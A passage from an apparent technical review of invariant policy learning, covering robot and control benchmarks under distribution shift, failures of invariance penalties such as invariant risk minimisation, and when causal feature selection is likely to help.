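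In the second test, a simulated robot had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and then had to use grey ones. Over ten training runs each, the reward with grey keys averaged 0.85 for the new method and 0.80 for standard training. Standard training's results varied widely between runs, so the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The new method's results were more consistent. Here too, the unstable observation, the key's colour, is irrelevant to the best action.

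The third test involves a simulated robot that opens doors. The robot was trained on hinges with a friction of 0 or 0.1 and tested on much stiffer ones. At a friction of 1.1, the success rate was 99.0% with the new method and 96.6% with standard training. At 1.5, the rates were 81.0% and 78.2%, with standard deviations of about 13 percentage points over five runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The methods differed more clearly in how the robot opened the door. With the new method, it learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs. With standard training, it did so in one run, used the outside of the hook in three, and mixed the two in the fifth.

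Friction is a hidden variable that changes what an action achieves, and the theory of invariant bandit policies assumes that the environment does not change such variables. The method could still work because one way of opening the door works well at many levels of friction. This result supports looking for actions that remain good across environments, but it does not test the selection of covariates. All three tasks also let the system practise in simulation, whereas a hospital has to learn from past records.

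In their 2025 survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues report a stronger result on variants of a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. Their algorithm closed 99.8–100% of a performance gap caused by misleading features. But it was built to ignore those features, so the experiment shows the benefit of ignoring them once they are known and doesn't test the harder problem of finding them from data.

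### Failures of invariance penalties

Invariant Policy Optimization builds on invariant risk minimisation, a prediction method that adds a training penalty if the best predictor on top of the learned representation differs between environments. A related method, risk extrapolation, penalises differences between environments in the size of the prediction errors.

Nastl and Hardt tested these and three similar methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also cite an earlier comparison on images by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which no method for adapting to new environments systematically outperformed ordinary pooled training. They also cite Rosenfeld and colleagues, who identified major failures of invariant risk minimisation.

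Kostin and colleagues show how such a failure arises in their disease example. Suppose two training environments differ only in the first cause. Any set of features that includes this cause then passes an invariance test, even if it also includes the unstable symptom. Both penalty methods return the pooled predictor, whose error in a new environment has no upper limit. Peters and colleagues' procedure returns only the first cause, and the resulting predictor also has unlimited error because it does not account for the shift in the second cause.

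The choice of penalty also matters. In the linear bandit, the best weight on X1 is the same in the hospitals with g = 1/2 and g = 2, so invariant risk minimisation would not penalise using X1. Risk extrapolation could detect a problem, because the mean squared errors under action 0 are 1.8 and 1.2. Neither penalty helps if the training hospitals have the same g. These failures apply to policies that rely on a model of the expected reward.

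### Which tasks are likely to benefit

Causal features performed best in none of the 16 tabular tasks, so those tasks cannot show which properties separate successes from failures. The other experiments and the calculations suggest which properties to measure.

The most informative measure compares how much each covariate's relation to the outcome changes between environments with how much the covariate helps in training. A change in the covariate's distribution is not enough to show that this relation has changed. For a policy, the relevant relation is between the covariate and the difference in reward between actions.

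The number of training environments matters less than whether they differ in the way future ones will. In the control task, going from two to ten environments helped because each had new distractors. In the disease example, if the environments differed only in the first cause, the unstable symptom would go undetected no matter how many environments there were.

A practical check is to hold out each training environment in turn and compare an invariant policy with one that uses all covariates. If the policy with all covariates always performs better, the data provide no reason to drop any for shifts of the size seen so far. A hospital may still drop some if it has outside reasons to expect a reversal, such as a planned change in how the laboratory takes measurements.

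Finally, a few outcomes from the new environment can reduce the need to decide in advance. For prediction, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of outcomes needed to choose reliably between two models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new environment. No method can succeed with far fewer. In their example, Δ is 0.083 at t = 1.5 and 0.83 at t = 3, so the smaller shift requires about ten times as many outcomes. Their guarantee holds only above a minimum number of outcomes, which grows with the number of features. Choosing between policies would usually take more outcomes, because each one shows the reward of only one action.
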